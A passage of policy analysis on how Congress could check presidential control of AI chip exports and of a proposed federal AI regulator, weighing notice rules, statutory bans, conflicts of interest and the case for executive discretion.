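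The procedure still has some effect. Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to win the 1986 vote. Administrations often consult senior members of Congress before announcing a sale, so some unpopular proposals never reach a vote. A chip notice would also create a dated public record, including the department's certifications, before the exports began.

What happens if Congress does nothing matters more than the length of the notice.

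| Rule for a chip sale | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop a sale the president wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present law | The sale goes ahead | A new law, passed over his veto by two-thirds of each house |
| Notice, then a chance to disapprove | The sale goes ahead after 30 days | Two-thirds of each house |
| Approval by Congress required | The sale doesn't happen | One house declining to approve it |
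| Ban written into statute | The sale doesn't happen | One house declining to change the law |

Under the second rule, the new Democratic majority would still struggle. Gioino reports a projection of 248 Democratic seats in the House, where an override takes 290 votes if every member is present, so at least 42 Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party. Under the third rule, a majority in one house would be enough. This would give Congress a real veto, but it would also let either house delay a sensible sale for reasons unrelated to security.

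The AI OVERWATCH Act also omits chip exports to the UAE, where the president's family has the most at stake. It covers licences for countries of concern such as China, so it addresses the conflict arising from Trump's Nvidia shares, but the UAE is a partner. The bill would not have required notice to Congress of either the approval of 35,000 chips for G42 or the July 2026 rule. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring notice of any approval above a certain size, whatever the destination, or of any approval that benefits a foreign official who does business with the president's family.

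### Controls written into statute

The defence bill's statutory ban would be much harder for a president to undo than a BIS rule, which he can have rewritten in a day. It would also make the commitment more credible to allies, who would expect it to survive a change of mind in the White House.

Chip controls need frequent revision, and a statute is hard to revise. An 18-month ban reduces that problem but requires Congress to act again before it expires. Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, objects on different grounds, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should go through without chip controls that would harm the American chip industry.

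The second weakness is that the president enforces the law. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times until a sale went through a year later. His public reasons included the app's popularity and a wish for time to negotiate. One of the buyers was MGX, which the Democratic senators said in their June letter got its stake at a bargain price. The episode shows that a president can set aside a clear statutory deadline for a year with no practical penalty, since courts rarely order the government to enforce a law. It doesn't show that MGX's dealings with the Trump family affected the sale.

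Chip tracking could make it harder to quietly leave a chip ban unenforced. If exporters had to report the location of chips to both Congress and BIS, a congressional committee could see that chips had gone missing without waiting for inspectors to say so. At the December hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department

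Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would create a regulator for the most advanced AI systems. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

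A good reason to choose Commerce is that it already runs the chip controls and has a centre that tests AI models. But the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, who might therefore overrule staff who wanted to block a model made by a company in which the president owns shares. A president whose family had invested in one AI developer could also use the power to block against its competitors, and might be too easily convinced that their models were risky.

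Making the regulator an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms, offers less protection than it used to. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, while lawsuits over their dismissals continued. Lawmakers who want some independence could rely less on who leads the regulator and more on what it must do in public. The law could require it to publish its staff's findings, give a written reason for overruling them and send both to Congress. The law could also let courts review the regulator's decisions, unlike with chip rules, and leave states free to enforce their own safety laws. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's attorney general could still act against a company that the federal regulator had spared.

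### The case for leaving decisions to the president

Supporters of executive discretion have good arguments. The oldest are in the *Federalist Papers*, where Alexander Hamilton praised the "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" of a single executive. If BIS learns that a buyer is passing chips to a hostile army, it should be able to cut off supplies immediately. Some of the best evidence about diversion comes from spies and intercepted messages that officials can't discuss in an open hearing. A president can also trade access to chips for concessions from another government, which is harder if Congress might reject the deal.

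The arguments for presidential speed and secrecy are strongest for tightening export controls. A 30-day wait before a sale does little harm unless the buyer has an emergency, and committees already hear classified evidence about arms sales in private. Congress could let the president restrict exports immediately but require a wait before relaxing the restrictions, which would keep most of the benefit of speed. The remaining drawback would be diplomatic, since a foreign government would have to treat an American offer of chips as provisional for a month.

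Congress could handle the workload of notices if it examined only the largest closely, since the extra H200 applications that BIS expected would come to about two a week.

Supporters also point out that voters choose the president and can punish him for bad decisions. The November elections partly support this argument, because the president's party lost both houses and, according to NPR, voters' concerns included perceived public corruption. But voters were judging dozens of issues, above all the cost of living, and Trump cannot run again. Voters also can't punish a conflict they don't know about, and the Emirati stake stayed secret for a year.

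Many members of Congress own shares in technology companies. Requiring their approval for chip sales would give some of them a new reason to trade on what they know and a new way to help companies whose shares they own. A review procedure would therefore need a rule barring members who vote on chip exports from owning chip makers' shares. The corruption risk would still be lower than with one decision-maker, because a counterparty would have to win over a majority of each house instead of one family.
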